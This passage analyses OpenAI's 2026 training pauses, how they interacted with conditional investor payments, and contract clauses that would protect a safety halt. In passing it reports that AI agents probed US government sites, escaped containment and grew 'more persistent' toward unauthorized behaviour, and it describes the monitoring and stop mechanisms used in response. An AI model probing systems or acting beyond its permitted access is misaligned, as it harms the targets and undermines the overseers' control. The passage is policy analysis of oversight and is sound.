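OpenAI announced the pause on September 25 without an end date, saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later gave the dates as September 20 to October 1. Investors who heard the news in September could not have known that the pause would last only eleven days.

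Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

OpenAI has not published what the halts cost. It wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring it introduced also adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI spent about $52 million a day on research and development in 2025, so eleven completely idle days would have cost about $570 million. This is only a rough guide, because spending was probably higher in 2026 and the pause covered only part of OpenAI's research.

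### Who ordered the halts

OpenAI's management most likely ordered all of the pauses. Under the usual procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The August and September posts about Astra attribute the pauses to the company and do not mention the SSC. Beaumont reported that researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) described the decision as OpenAI's own.

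There is no public evidence that the SSC ordered any of these halts. It may have acted privately, since Kolter testified in May that it had twice before requested delays to models. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September, but the failed containment explains that month's pause well enough without his influence.

Some halts have to happen faster than a committee of part-time directors can act. Under the August rules, a serious alert goes to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

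A funding condition is likely to affect how long a halt lasts more than whether it begins. An engineer with half an hour to investigate an alert is unlikely to be thinking about a funding deadline, but executives deciding two weeks later whether to restart the run have more time and more reason to think about money. The SSC could matter most at that later stage, by insisting that a pause continue when management wants to end it. The 2026 halts don't show whether it could do that, because management chose to halt and there is no sign that the committee disagreed about when to resume.

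### How much money was still due

Most of the halts came after investors had paid the money publicly known to be conditional. SoftBank completed its 2025 investment in December of that year. Amazon had paid the last of its $50 billion by July 31, 2026, before OpenAI announced the two-week pause, slowed Astra or withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

The one possible overlap is in July, when Amazon made its final payment and the Hugging Face incident happened. After the incident, OpenAI immediately stopped some research work that could run code or reach the internet. Amazon may have paid before the incident, or known about it and paid anyway, but either way the halt didn't prevent the payment.

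OpenAI was probably still due some unconditional money during the September pause. If SoftBank and Nvidia were each paying $30 billion in three equal instalments, with the last due in the autumn, OpenAI was waiting for about $20 billion. As far as is publicly known, a halt did not put those payments at risk.

OpenAI therefore had little or no known conditional funding to lose when it halted in August and September. The halt is good evidence that management will accept some delay for safety, but very weak evidence about what management would do if a halt endangered $20 billion.

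OpenAI raised funding in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the pauses do not seem to have deterred investors. The pauses may have contributed to the valuation being lower than OpenAI first sought, but so may many other factors, and it was still far above the March valuation. OpenAI had resumed training by then, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October, so investors did not have to decide whether to fund a company in the middle of a pause.

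### Why short halts say little about long ones

A company can often make up for a two-week halt by shortening a later test or moving staff to another project, and its customers may never notice. If the halt lasts a year, the company has to pay for data centres it isn't fully using while its competitors release better models. A year of research spending at the 2025 rate would use up most of SoftBank's $22.5 billion payment. Raising the next round without a date for the next model would be a harder problem.

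OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the 2026 halts. Customers do not want a model that ignores their instructions, and a developer whose models break into other companies' computers may face lawsuits and new regulation. TechSpot noted that the Hugging Face attack had already led to a Senate investigation. In these cases, halting probably served both safety and long-term profit. A tougher test would be a model that customers want and regulators permit, but that the SSC thinks is too dangerous.

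Engineers could also work directly on the problems behind the August and September pauses. They could isolate a training environment from the internet and test whether a model could get out. An open-ended stop would be more likely if OpenAI found a model whose behaviour it could not correct by any known method. Nobody could then promise investors that more engineering would end the halt.

The industry has so far avoided a stop of that kind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some releases, but that "neither is stopping". Condon reported in September that OpenAI expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged. More short pauses would usefully show that OpenAI has made them routine, but not that it could survive a long one.

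Siddiqui reports that Altman has discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, and notes that agreement might be difficult to reach. If the main developers all stopped together, each would have less reason to fear losing customers to the others, but their funding deadlines would still apply. A developer due to receive $10 billion for a model in December might refuse to join a pause in October even if it trusted all its competitors to comply.

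### Contract terms that would protect a halt

The simplest remedy is a deadline that stops running during a halt. If a developer must meet a condition by December 31 and the SSC orders a 60-day pause in October, the investor would extend the deadline to March 1. As long as the halt delays the work by no more than 60 days, the chance of meeting the condition stays about the same, and the expected cost in the formula falls to roughly zero.

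SoftBank's 2025 contract allowed for an extension into early 2026, which shows that an investor will accept a movable deadline. A lawyer could add a safety halt to the grounds for extension in such an agreement without changing its other terms.

Another drafting model is the "Specified Event" clause in Amazon's contract, which apparently let Amazon delay payment. A similar clause could protect the developer by defining a safety halt, requiring prompt notice of when it began and ended, and extending the deadline by the same number of days.

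Investors would reasonably worry that a company running late for ordinary reasons could call the delay a safety halt to gain more time. The contract could extend the deadline only when the SSC orders the halt or confirms in writing that it is necessary. It could also limit the total extension, perhaps to 180 days. The first safeguard would work only if the SSC were independent, but most of its members also sit on the company's board.

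A longer deadline doesn't provide cash during the halt, so a developer that needs the instalment to pay its bills may still have to resume before the danger has passed. To reduce this risk, the investor could agree to pay part of the money on the original date, or the developer could keep a reserve from earlier payments. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of losses, a six-month reserve would have been about $10.5 billion, less than a tenth of the $122 billion it raised in 2026. OpenAI would need more now if its losses have grown, and it would have to avoid spending the reserve on computing power.

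Refund rights need a different solution, because the developer may have spent the money long before it halts. The contract could also extend the refund deadline, or give investors extra shares instead of cash if the developer misses it. Extra shares would dilute the other owners' stakes, but the developer would not have to find billions of dollars during a halt. The parties could also state that a safety halt is not a breach of contract and does not by itself allow an investor to cancel a later payment.

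When the investor is also a supplier, the developer's purchase contracts may matter more than its investment contract. An extended deadline helps little if the developer still has to pay for computers it isn't using. A right to postpone some purchases, or to resell unused capacity, would reduce that cost. Amazon and Nvidia would lose sales under such a term, so they would probably ask for a higher price or a larger order in return.

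An investor might grant an extension of a few months at little cost, especially if the price it pays is fixed and the company's value is rising, as was the case for SoftBank in October 2025. Protecting an open-ended halt would cost much more, because the investor would have to keep money available without knowing whether the company would ever need it. If the protection were limited to 180 days, the deadline would start to run again on the 181st day, whether or not the developer had solved the problem.
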